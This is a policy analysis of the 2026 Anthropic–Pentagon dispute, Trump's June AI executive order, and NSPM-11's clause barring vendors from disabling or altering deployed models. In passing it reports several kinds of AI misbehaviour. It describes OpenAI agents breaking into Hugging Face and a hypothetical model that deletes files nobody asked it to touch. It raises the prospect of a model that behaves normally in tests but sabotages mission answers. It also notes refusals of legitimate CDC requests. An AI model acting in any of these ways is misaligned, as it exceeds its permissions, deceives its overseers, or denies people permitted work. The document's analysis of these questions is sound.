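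At the start of December 2026, the section 4713 designation still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on those systems. Civilian agencies could use Claude, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had not settled their dispute.

### The replacements, and the return of Anthropic by another door

In March, Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Replacing it took longer than a post on X had suggested. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September, officials told Vincent that all the classified work would be on other models within weeks (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off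 Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The terms that the replacement vendors accepted are less clear. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break on 27 February. In an internal memo that leaked soon afterward, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, but his remark suggests that OpenAI's terms included some kind of safeguard. Vendors that signed after Hegseth's July deadline for "any lawful use" language have probably accepted that phrase. They may still have kept their own technical safeguards, which a contract can permit without giving the vendor any say over missions.

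Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted to work with Anthropic again. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. The NSA began using Mythos at about that time, according to news reports cited in Lin's August order. A month earlier, Hegseth, whose department includes the NSA, had declared Anthropic's products a danger to its systems. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, that agencies were eager for the model but the White House would not tell them whether they could have it.

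### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case starts from accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. A company sets its usage policy without any of these checks and can change it whenever it likes. On this view, a supplier's disapproval should not matter if the law permits an operation and the elected government wants it.

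Anthropic's limits also raised a practical concern. If missiles were coming in faster than people could react, a commander might want software to choose which to shoot down first, and whether that counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" could depend on how Anthropic reads its own policy. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but needing to make such a call would be enough to worry a commander. At a hearing in July, according to Lawfare's summary, the government added that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to serve a private view of morality. While Claude was the only model in the classified cloud, Anthropic's limits worked almost like government policy.

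Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it believes the product cannot safely handle. It knows more than the Pentagon does about how its models fail. The appeal to law is also weaker than it sounds, because the executive branch writes many of the rules itself. For example, the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, which is its own policy, so a vendor that agrees to "all lawful uses" of its model in weapons is also agreeing to whatever later versions allow. On surveillance, Amodei argued that Congress has not yet decided what it thinks about tools this powerful. Anthropic never tried to keep the work, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

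The Pentagon's argument seems to justify not buying from Anthropic, and even Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its vendors. The argument is a much weaker reason to bar other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and it doesn't justify telling them to stop all business with Anthropic.

### Whether the memorandum was a response

NSPM-11 does not name any company, but its contract provisions make a strong case for reading it as a response to Anthropic. On 2 March, Michael warned in a memorandum that a vendor could "disable" a model or "alter the behavior of the model" during operations. Three months later, the vendor-control clause in NSPM-11 required that no company be able to do roughly those things. Trump's order on ending contracts also covers models supplied through a subcontractor, which is how the Pentagon got Claude Gov. The government had claimed in court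 that its ordinary contracting powers could not deal properly with Anthropic as a subcontractor. By June, Lin had suspended one of the two designations but left agencies free to end contracts lawfully, so ordering them to use that power was an obvious next step.

The timing also fits, but it is weaker evidence. On 4 June, the day before Trump signed the memorandum, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsidering the designation, but a memorandum this detailed must have taken much longer than a day to prepare.

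One objection is that the demand for unrestricted use was already department policy before the break. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the Pentagon had been pressing the same demand on Anthropic since the fall, and those talks may have influenced the January strategy. A stronger objection is that the vendor-control clause fits Anthropic poorly. It bars vendors from being able to interfere with deployed models, which Anthropic turned out to be unable to do, and it does not mention usage policies, which were the subject of the dispute. The drafters may have been responding to Michael's fears rather than to the facts that came out in court, or they may have been thinking about vendors in general, as Nguyen does.

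The provisions on contracts would probably read differently without the dispute. Most of the rest, on hiring, computing centers, testing and the theft of American models, has little to do with Anthropic. Trump had ordered the review of Biden's memorandum before the Pentagon began using Claude Gov.

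## June 2026: the executive order and the memorandum

Trump signed two directives on AI in the first week of June 2026. The first was Executive Order 14409, signed on Tuesday 2 June, which mostly concerns AI models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said that one such model, its own Mythos, had found thousands of vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The order sought AI developers' help with this problem. NSPM-11, signed on Friday 5 June, toughened the government's contracts with those developers over a separate issue.

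In late May the White House invited top AI executives to the order's signing, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett (2026), *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The final text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). SiliconANGLE reports that the original draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release, but the version Trump signed reduced this to 30.

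### What the executive order asks of agencies and developers

Trump gives orders to agencies and makes offers to companies. The agencies' tasks, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), came with short deadlines. By 2 July:

- the Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War had to give priority to defending national security systems and the Pentagon's own networks;
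- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks, had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools;
- the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where government and industry could pool reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs;
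- the Office of Management and Budget had to look for grant money for AI tools that detect such flaws.

The government's personnel office had until 1 August to widen its hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Trump also told the Attorney General, without setting a deadline, to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Section 3 of the order covers frontier developers. Officials were to create a classified set of tests of a model's hacking ability, also by 1 August, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. A developer that chooses to take part can ask for this decision while a model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners",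 such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, not the public one, officials might see a model well over a month before the public does.

Under Biden, a civilian institute in the Commerce Department was the main contact for this kind of testing. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and left Commerce a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, meaning giving models human values, toward protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

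No developer has to take part, and Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for a new model. This clause gives companies limited protection because it restricts only what officials can do under that section. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that the clause does not affect export controls, and that a model with the "covered" label would be a strong candidate for them. The Congressional Research Service also mentions, as a separate approach, that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knew of this would probably be more reluctant to decline a voluntary review.

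### What agencies have done under the order

CISA was the first agency to act, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, announced on 4 June that a binding directive under the order would follow within days (Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026)). On 10 June the agency issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, described in a CISA (2026) bulletin. The directive requires federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws first. They rank each flaw by how exposed the machine is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage they could then do. In some cases, federal agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair. The bulletin mentions AI only as something that may shorten the time defenders have.

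The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). This was twelve days after the deadline, though the clearinghouse was already taking in reports. The Treasury manages it, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives the reports. A senior official told reporters that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would search for flaws (CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). The Pentagon also takes part. Hegseth, who had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk four months earlier, called GOLD EAGLE "the vanguard of America's cyber defense" in the announcement (White House, 2026). Funding may be a problem, since the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according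 to the Congressional Research Service.

The framework for developers is the hardest part to assess because the White House has kept it secret. In June, before the framework existed, OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials went over the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have largely had to rely on memory.

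Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed at the meetings. The government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log everyone who did. Only closed models count as covered, although officials told companies the same day that they were considering adding open-weight ones (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). A covered model must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework defines neither clearly. A month later, in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), one source described the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. This is odd because Trump had ordered a measured threshold. The NSA may have set a classified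 one, or it may not have finished.

The September report also revealed that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. Such an incident had already happened by then, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The White House replied that it was still working with industry on implementation. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

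Critics on both sides of the debate over regulation objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" in private (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only tech companies know what is in it (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)). Another concern was that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

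Mingyan Liu makes the most detailed criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objecting that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models and that the agencies keep the final decision. Liu also wants public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to the most capable models. The second proposal seems easier to accept. There is good reason to keep hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a published one, but that hardly applies to the criteria for accepting a bank or a power company as a trusted partner.

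At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a roundtable with Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They made voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The agreement takes the same voluntary approach as Trump's June order, though the order did not call for it.

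### The memorandum's purpose and four pillars

In NSPM-11 Trump turns from what AI companies release to what the government itself uses. He gives the purpose in section 1. AI can protect troops, make operations more precise and so spare civilians, and keep the United States technically ahead of its adversaries. He wants people in the military and intelligence agencies to have the best tools and "full confidence" that they will be available, which requires a supply chain that nobody can cut in wartime. The policy in section 2 has four pillars:

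- Adoption: agencies are to find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies are to start from commercial or open-source products, from large and small suppliers, and fit them to the job. They may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and should share the results with one another where possible.
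- Assurance: AI systems have to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies have to test them. This pillar also contains the vendor-control clause.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance at every level.

In section 6, Trump defines two of the terms used under assurance. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. He does not specify who should hold these abilities, which matters because developers do most of the steering when they train a model.

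The accountability pillar adds the least, because most of what it forbids was already illegal. EPIC calls it "lip service". Small Wars Journal observes that Trump kept Biden's language on civil liberties but dropped the layers of review before an agency could deploy a system.

Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements for companies (*National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, 2026).

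### Eleven deadlines

Section 3 covers rules, section 4 technical capabilities, and section 5 staff, training, research and security practices. This order does not follow that of the pillars. Most of the tasks with deadlines support adoption or assurance. Adaptation has one such task of its own, which is to create exchanges for agencies to share data and models. Accountability depends mainly on the two September documents about AI use and autonomous weapons.

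| Due in 2026 | Task and section | Responsible | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, 3(a) | Secretary of War | No requirement; earlier versions are public |
| 3 September | Policy on AI use in national security systems, 3(c) | Committee on National Security Systems; OMB Director | No requirement |
| 3 September | Annex on sensitive issues, 3(d) | No official named | Classified |
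| 3 September | Roadmap for access to advanced computing, 4(b) | President's science and technology adviser; OMB Director | No requirement |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing of models from several vendors, 4(a) | Secretary of War; Director of National Intelligence; heads of other agencies with intelligence units | No requirement |
| 3 October | Partnerships with companies to protect models, 4(c) | Secretaries of War and Energy; Director of National Intelligence; NSA Director | No requirement |
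| 3 October | Exchanges of data and models between agencies, 4(f) | Director of National Intelligence; Secretaries of War and Energy; NSA Director | No requirement |
| 3 October | Reserve of outside AI experts, 5(b) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, with the Secretary of Homeland Security | No requirement |
| 3 October | AI training curriculum, 5(c) | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War | No requirement |
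| 3 October | Joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices, 5(e) | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War; NSA Director | Expected, after White House review |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI, 5(f) | Secretary of War, through the NSA Director; Director of National Intelligence | Only "where appropriate"; may be classified |

Only the annex has to be secret, but Trump mentions publication for just two of the other ten products. If a deadline passes and nothing appears, the agency may have missed it or may have finished the work and kept it internal. Officials can also meet some of the requirements without achieving much, because they only have to "initiate" the exchanges and "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve. They do have to "develop and implement" the curriculum.

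Several important instructions have no deadline. They include the order to end contracts, the wider use of special hiring powers, research on making AI more reliable, and the collection of intelligence on foreign AI. The Secretary of Energy is also to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, the department's AI program for science. Agency heads must review their own AI policies every year.

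### Where the two directives meet

The executive order is mainly about what a new model could do to everyone's computers, and the memorandum is about which models the military and intelligence agencies use and on what terms. The two overlap on national security systems. In the order, Trump told the Committee on National Security Systems to strengthen the cyber defense of those systems, and in the memorandum he told it to write rules for AI in them.

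The NSA has the largest part in both the order and the memorandum. Its director decides which models the order covers. Under the memorandum, the agency helps companies protect their models from theft and helps write the government's testing methods. Those methods should show whether a system is secure and works properly on a mission, while the order's benchmark measures how much harm a hacker could do with a model. A frontier model that the Pentagon wanted to buy might go through both kinds of test, and could do well on one and badly on the other.

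In the memorandum, Trump encourages agencies to adapt open-weight models, but the framework under the order, as described to companies in August, excludes them. An agency could therefore build on a powerful open-weight model that had never gone through the pre-release review, though it would still have to test the finished system under the memorandum.

The two directives take conflicting approaches to developers. Under the order, a company lends the government an unreleased model and, the Congressional Research Service warns, may face probing questions about the model's design, its training data and the company's own safety tests. Under the memorandum, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with government policy. A company might reasonably worry that what it reveals in the review will count against it as a contractor. The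 order calls for limits on use and disclosure, which could prevent this, but the details are in the unpublished framework. At the same time, a company that depends on Pentagon contracts will find it harder to turn down a voluntary request.

Officials can manage this conflict by keeping the review separate from purchasing. Much of the rest of the order and the memorandum fits together well. A developer that shares a model early needs to know that nobody will steal it from the government, and the partnerships under section 4(c) offer help with security. The Congressional Research Service reads that section as support for the order's aims.

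### How the White House and outside analysts presented them

The White House made little effort to present the order and the memorandum as a package. Neither text cites the other, and the White House fact sheet on the memorandum mentions the order only in a list of Trump's actions on AI. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its statement on the order, the White House promised to work "hand-in-hand" with industry and denied that the administration was "in the business of picking winners and losers". The denial was strange because the government was then defending in court its attempt to cut off Anthropic.

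In an alert, the law firm Crowell & Moring described the memorandum and the executive order together as a continued effort to assert a far-reaching AI policy through executive action.

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum as "meaningful steps" to modernize defense and intelligence institutions, in a statement by Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. But two months later, the group attacked the secrecy of the framework under the executive order.

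## From 5 June: barring vendors from disabling or changing deployed models

The vendor-control clause is a single sentence in section 2(c) of NSPM-11. It applied from the day Trump signed, and he set no deadline for agencies to carry it out. In the text the White House released, he tells the national security enterprise to make sure that no company and no adversary is able to block people from using an AI system they depend on for their missions, to shut it down or weaken it, or to "materially modify" it. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes after "materially modify". Agencies can comply "through contractual clauses or other means".

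Trump defined almost none of these terms, so agencies have to interpret them:

- "Shall ensure" puts the duty on agencies. A vendor owes nothing until an agency writes a term into its contract.
- "Commercial entity" covers more than the company that trained the model. It also takes in the cloud company that runs the computers and the contractor that built the model into, say, a targeting tool.
- "Adversary" brings in hackers and foreign intelligence services. No agency can guarantee that none of them could ever degrade a system, so "ensure" probably means a high standard of security here.
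- "Possesses the capability" makes a vendor's record and intentions irrelevant. A company that has never interrupted a service, and has no wish to, still falls short if it could.
- "Materially" separates important changes from trivial ones, but Trump did not say where the line is. New weights would surely count. A new standing instruction that the vendor adds to every request might count too, since it can alter a model's answers a great deal without touching the weights.
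- "Depend on for their missions" leaves out a chatbot on trial. It might also leave out a model that an agency could replace within minutes with another company's, though an official would be rash to rely on that reading.

The mention of contracts fits badly with the word "capability", because a vendor that promises never to switch off a model can still do it. An agency can use the contract to remove the capability, for example by requiring the vendor to hand over the model's weights and give up any connection to them, or it can accept a promise backed by penalties. Removing the capability is closer to what Trump wrote, but agencies will probably settle for promises in much of their unclassified work.

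### What the government may approve

The sentence is also ambiguous about approval. If "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies only to "materially modify", no company may have the ability to block, disable or degrade a system, even with the government's consent, and consent matters only for changes. If the phrase applies to all the verbs, a company may take part in shutting down a model as long as it cannot do so alone. A shutdown switch that required action by both the company and an agency would then be allowed.

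Courts have a rule of thumb that supports each reading. One is that a qualifying phrase applies only to the words just before it, and the lack of a comma before "without" supports that reading here. The other is that a phrase at the end of a list of parallel verbs applies to the whole list. A court is unlikely to settle the question because nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum, so the officials who write the contracts will decide.

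Commentators disagree too. In Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen applies the phrase to every verb, while the law firm Crowell & Moring omits it when quoting the sentence. Nguyen's reading is more sensible in practice. A company can always turn off its own machines, so the stricter reading would bar agencies from using a model on a vendor's servers for any mission that depended on the model. It would also stop an agency from arranging for a vendor to shut down a model that an intruder had taken over.

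### Who controls a model in each arrangement

How much power a vendor keeps depends mostly on where the weights are and who runs the computers.

| Action | Vendor's own servers | Classified cloud region | Government's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | Vendor | Cloud company or agency | Agency |
| Update it | Vendor, at any time | Vendor supplies a new version; cloud company and agency test and install it | Agency, if it has a new version |
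| Retire it | Vendor | Cloud company or agency | Agency |
| Filter its answers | Vendor | Whoever runs the filter software in the region | Agency |
| Change its refusals | Vendor | Vendor, but only in a new version | Vendor, in a new version; agency, if it can retrain the model |

A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can, without asking anyone, close an agency's account, replace the model overnight, or retire it on the same schedule as for every other customer. It can also run software that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

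While a vendor runs the machines that host a model, a contract can restrict how the vendor uses its power to disable or change the model, but cannot remove that power. The vendor might promise to keep a named version running for a fixed period, make no material changes without written approval, and keep serving the agency during a dispute. An agency could add escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the weights and gives it to the government if the vendor stops the service. But the agency would need suitable computers ready, or it could go weeks without a model.

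The developer has much less power in a classified cloud region. It cannot access a deployed model, as Lin found in Anthropic's case, and can change the model only by training a complete replacement, which the cloud company and the agency then test. Claude Gov came with a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

The cloud company is the one that can interfere here, because it runs the machines. The Pentagon could require that company to get an official's approval before any shutdown, to keep the model running during a dispute, and to help move it elsewhere if the company leaves the business. Public discussion of the vendor-control clause has been almost entirely about AI developers, which seems a mistake, because a cloud company can shut down a model on classified networks more directly than any developer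 can.

An agency comes closest to what Trump asks for by keeping the model's weights on its own computers. The software that runs the model could still include a license key that expires, or someone could tamper with the file of weights. The contract can forbid expiring keys and remote connections. To detect tampering, the agency can compute a cryptographic hash of the file when it tests the model, then check it each time it loads the model. The hash is a short string that almost certainly changes if even one number in the file does. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the test, but not that the original was sound.

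The vendor could also revoke the agency's license. If the agency kept using the model, it might have to pay, but a court would be unlikely to order it to stop, because a federal statute generally limits copyright owners to suing the government for money.

The law firm Ward & Berry, in *Harden It or Ship It?*, argues that the vendor-control clause is much harder to reconcile with open-weight models, because their developers expect other people to modify and redistribute them. The firm advises companies that offer such models to have an answer ready. I think they have a fairly good one, since someone who modifies their own copy doesn't change the agency's, and no developer can withdraw weights it has already published. However, the agency lacks a supplier with a duty to fix the model, and it may know little about how the developer trained it.

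### An urgent security patch

Suppose a vendor discovers a security flaw in the software that runs a model on its servers. It can fix the flaw within an hour, but if the fix materially changes a system that an agency depends on, the vendor has to wait for approval while attackers look for the same flaw.

The agency can avoid this by approving a type of change in advance. Its contract could let the vendor install security patches immediately, as long as the vendor reports each one within a day and does not change the weights or filters. Trump required "knowledge and approval", but his wording does not require a separate decision for each change.

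Emergency shutdowns are harder. If an intruder already controls the model, turning it off may be safest, but the vendor-control clause is meant to stop vendors from doing that. The agency could control the shutdown itself and keep someone on duty at all hours to act on the vendor's warning. This works better in a military operations center than in a small office that closes overnight.

### A safety fix and the next version

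A vendor might find that its model, when working as an agent, sometimes deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. A fix would change the model's behavior, so it would almost certainly be material. The vendor would need approval to install it on its own servers, and could only warn the agency and offer a new version if the model ran in a classified region or on government computers. In that case, the agency could keep using the faulty version as long as it liked, which is a drawback of giving the government full control. The contract should at least require the vendor to disclose serious faults promptly, since the vendor may learn of them first from other customers.

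New versions also give a vendor some influence that the vendor-control clause does not cover. In the September ruling for the Pentagon, two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel accepted that Anthropic might have no "kill switch" but noted that it shapes each new version of Claude through training. They wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

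They have a point, because a model a year out of date is a poor substitute for a current one. But section 2(c) covers the system that people already depend on. An agency that tests a new version and agrees to install it knows about the change and has approved it. If it dislikes the new version, it can keep the old one for a while and look for another supplier.

### Refusals that a model learned in training

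Developers train models to decline some requests. A biologist at a defense laboratory might ask for help analyzing a dangerous pathogen, and the model might refuse because it learned to treat such questions as suspicious. The commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, possibly for the same reason.

Whether section 2(c) covers refusals trained into a model depends on when the vendor must have the capability. A developer can shape refusals during training but cannot change the weights once they are in a classified region. If the agency found the refusals in testing and accepted the model anyway, it is hard to see how the developer is preventing anything. But training a model to work normally in tests and then give poor answers about, for example, planning a missile strike would come close to sabotage. The government's lawyers said they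 feared undisclosed guardrails of this kind from Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit majority took a broader view of a related statute, the 2018 act on supply-chain security. That act covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the word requires no bad motive. If officials read section 2(c) the same way, every developer would violate it, because every developer decides what its model will refuse. Trump can't have meant that, since he also wants agencies to buy from all the leading companies.

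An agency that wants to control refusals can use plainer contract terms. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*, an early draft of a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the civilian government, would have barred contractors from refusing to perform certain analyses because of their own discretionary policies. An agency can also test a model on realistic tasks before accepting it, or ask for the right to retrain it.

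### A usage limit in the contract

Many readers took the memorandum as an attack on usage policies. Breaking Defense reported that Trump had ordered agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Crowell & Moring and the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's article described it the same way. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, is closer to the text. It described the memorandum as barring companies from disabling deployed models.

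The broader reading has some support. Trump listed "prevent use of" separately from "disable", so it presumably means something else, and a vendor can prevent a use by legal or technical means. The adoption pillar also directs agencies to make frontier models "broadly available" to their staff, and a usage policy limits what staff can do with them.

The case against it seems better to me:

- A usage limit is a promise by the agency. It does not give the vendor a way to stop anything. Anthropic, for one, had no technical means of enforcing its limits.
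- The verbs apply to "an AI system". A contract that rules out one use leaves the rest of the system available.
- An agency that signs a contract knows of its limits and has approved them, so on Nguyen's reading of the approval phrase there is no violation.
- The drafters of NSPM-11 could have copied Hegseth's phrase "any lawful use" and did not.

A contract that lets the vendor suspend service when it believes the agency has broken the usage policy does give the vendor the capability to prevent use. A careful agency could agree to the usage limit but strike out the right to suspend, leaving the vendor able to complain, seek damages or decline to renew. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts already generally requires contractors to keep working while a dispute is pending.

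The question may not matter much for Pentagon contracts, since Hegseth separately ordered "any lawful use" language into all of them. It matters more for the CIA, the Department of Energy and other agencies outside his control. Nguyen separates two issues in the Anthropic dispute, who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do, and he thinks section 2(c) settles only who controls it. He thinks Congress should set the limits on lawful use.

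### The "pattern of conduct" test in section 3(b)

In section 3(b), Trump ordered the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. They must do so "to the maximum extent permissible by law". Like the vendor-control clause, this requirement has no deadline and has applied since 5 June.

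Trump divided the work using categories of computer system from a 2014 federal law on information security. The Pentagon's category extends beyond national security systems to any system run by or for the department whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on its mission. That could include an unclassified logistics network. The order does not cover a civilian agency's contract for ordinary office software.

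A pattern already implies repetition, so by adding "repeatedly" Trump probably meant that one refusal is not enough. The memorandum leaves open how many incidents make a pattern, whether conduct before 5 June counts, and whether it matters how a company treats its private customers. It also gives the company no right to see the accusations or answer them before an agency acts, although other laws may.

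Section 2 consists of instructions to agencies, so officials also have to work out what a company would need to do to be "inconsistent" with them. A vendor that twice changed a deployed model without telling the Pentagon would clearly qualify. A vendor that kept its newest model from the government for months might also qualify, because Trump wants such models in use "without delay". Ward & Berry tells contractors to treat the bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance as termination risks as well. If a company insisted on a usage limit in one negotiation after another, many officials would call that a pattern, but on the narrower reading of section 2(c) it would not conflict with any policy in section 2.

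A company's public criticism of the government should not count. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. Lin also ruled for Anthropic mainly on retaliation grounds. An agency that relies on section 3(b) would therefore be wise to document the company's conduct without citing its statements to newspapers.

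### What termination costs a company

Trump lets agencies choose between termination for default and termination for convenience. Termination for default is harder because an agency has to show that the contractor failed to do what the contract required, and usually has to offer a chance to fix the problem first. Conduct that conflicts with a presidential memorandum is not a breach of contract unless the contract contains a matching term. Until agencies add such terms, they will mostly have to rely on termination for convenience, which doesn't require the contractor to be at fault. A contractor can generally overturn a termination for convenience only by proving that the agency acted in bad faith or abused its discretion, and few succeed.

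Suppose an agency ends a one-year, $100 million contract after six months. If it terminates for convenience, it pays the vendor about $50 million for the half year of service, plus reasonable winding-down costs of, say, $3 million. The vendor loses the profit it expected from the other half. If the agency terminates for default, the vendor keeps the $50 million for service the agency accepted but recovers no winding-down costs. If the agency then pays a competitor $60 million to cover the remaining six months, the vendor may owe the agency the extra $10 million.

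The damage to the company's reputation may last longer. Agencies enter defaults in a database that contracting officers check before new awards, and bidders have to disclose recent ones. If the company appeals and wins, the termination usually becomes one for convenience, but an appeal can take years, and a startup whose main customer is the Pentagon might not survive that long.

Some of the Pentagon's largest AI deals are "other transactions", agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, so their own terms determine what each party owes. The administration has also proposed revising the ordinary rules, including those on contract terminations, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

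### Models supplied through a subcontractor

Section 3(b) also covers companies that supply their models as subcontractors. The government has no contract with a subcontractor to terminate, so it has to act against the prime contractor, the company that signed with the agency.

Suppose a prime contractor sells the Army a planning tool that runs on another company's model, and the Army decides that the model's developer has shown a pattern of bad conduct. Read literally, section 3(b) requires the Army to end the contract for the whole tool, even though the prime contractor did nothing wrong. The Army could do less harm by ending only the part that involves the model, or by having the prime contractor switch to another model. Since the order applies only as far as the law permits, officials probably have room to choose one of these options. But the prime contractor would still have to pay for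 the switch or bargain with the Army over who pays.

Ward & Berry expects prime contractors to try to protect themselves with more "flow-down" terms, which pass the government's requirements on to suppliers, along with audit rights and more questions about where a model comes from. A small integrator may struggle to meet these terms. It can ask a frontier developer to promise never to change a model without approval, but the developer may have millions of other customers and little reason to agree.

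### Waivers

Agency heads can keep working with a company that meets the test if the relationship is "necessary to responsibly steward" national security. They may, but need not, set up a waiver process for this. Possible grounds include urgent operations, testing, sharing threat intelligence and other mission-critical uses. Each waiver requires closer oversight and measures to reduce the risk, and can last no more than a year. The agency head must personally report it in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days.

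If an agency head grants a waiver on 1 October 2026, the report is due by 31 October and the waiver must end by 1 October 2027. The memorandum has no rule on what happens then, so the agency head could perhaps grant a new waiver for another year. But Trump called waivers "limited exceptions of a defined duration", and a waiver renewed every year would hardly be limited. Biden's framework expressly allowed officials to renew its waivers and required yearly public totals. Trump requires no publication and no report to Congress, so the public might never learn how many companies have a waiver.

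In June, Breaking Defense suggested that the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos model could be an early candidate for a waiver under section 3(b). A waiver might not be enough on its own, because it would not lift the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

### Contract language since June

After the memorandum came out, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government clearly wanted an easier way to get rid of contractors and subcontractors, and added, "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause." Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, likewise thought that everything would depend on the contracts. LexBlog noted that the Pentagon had announced its planned "any lawful use" language without releasing the wording.

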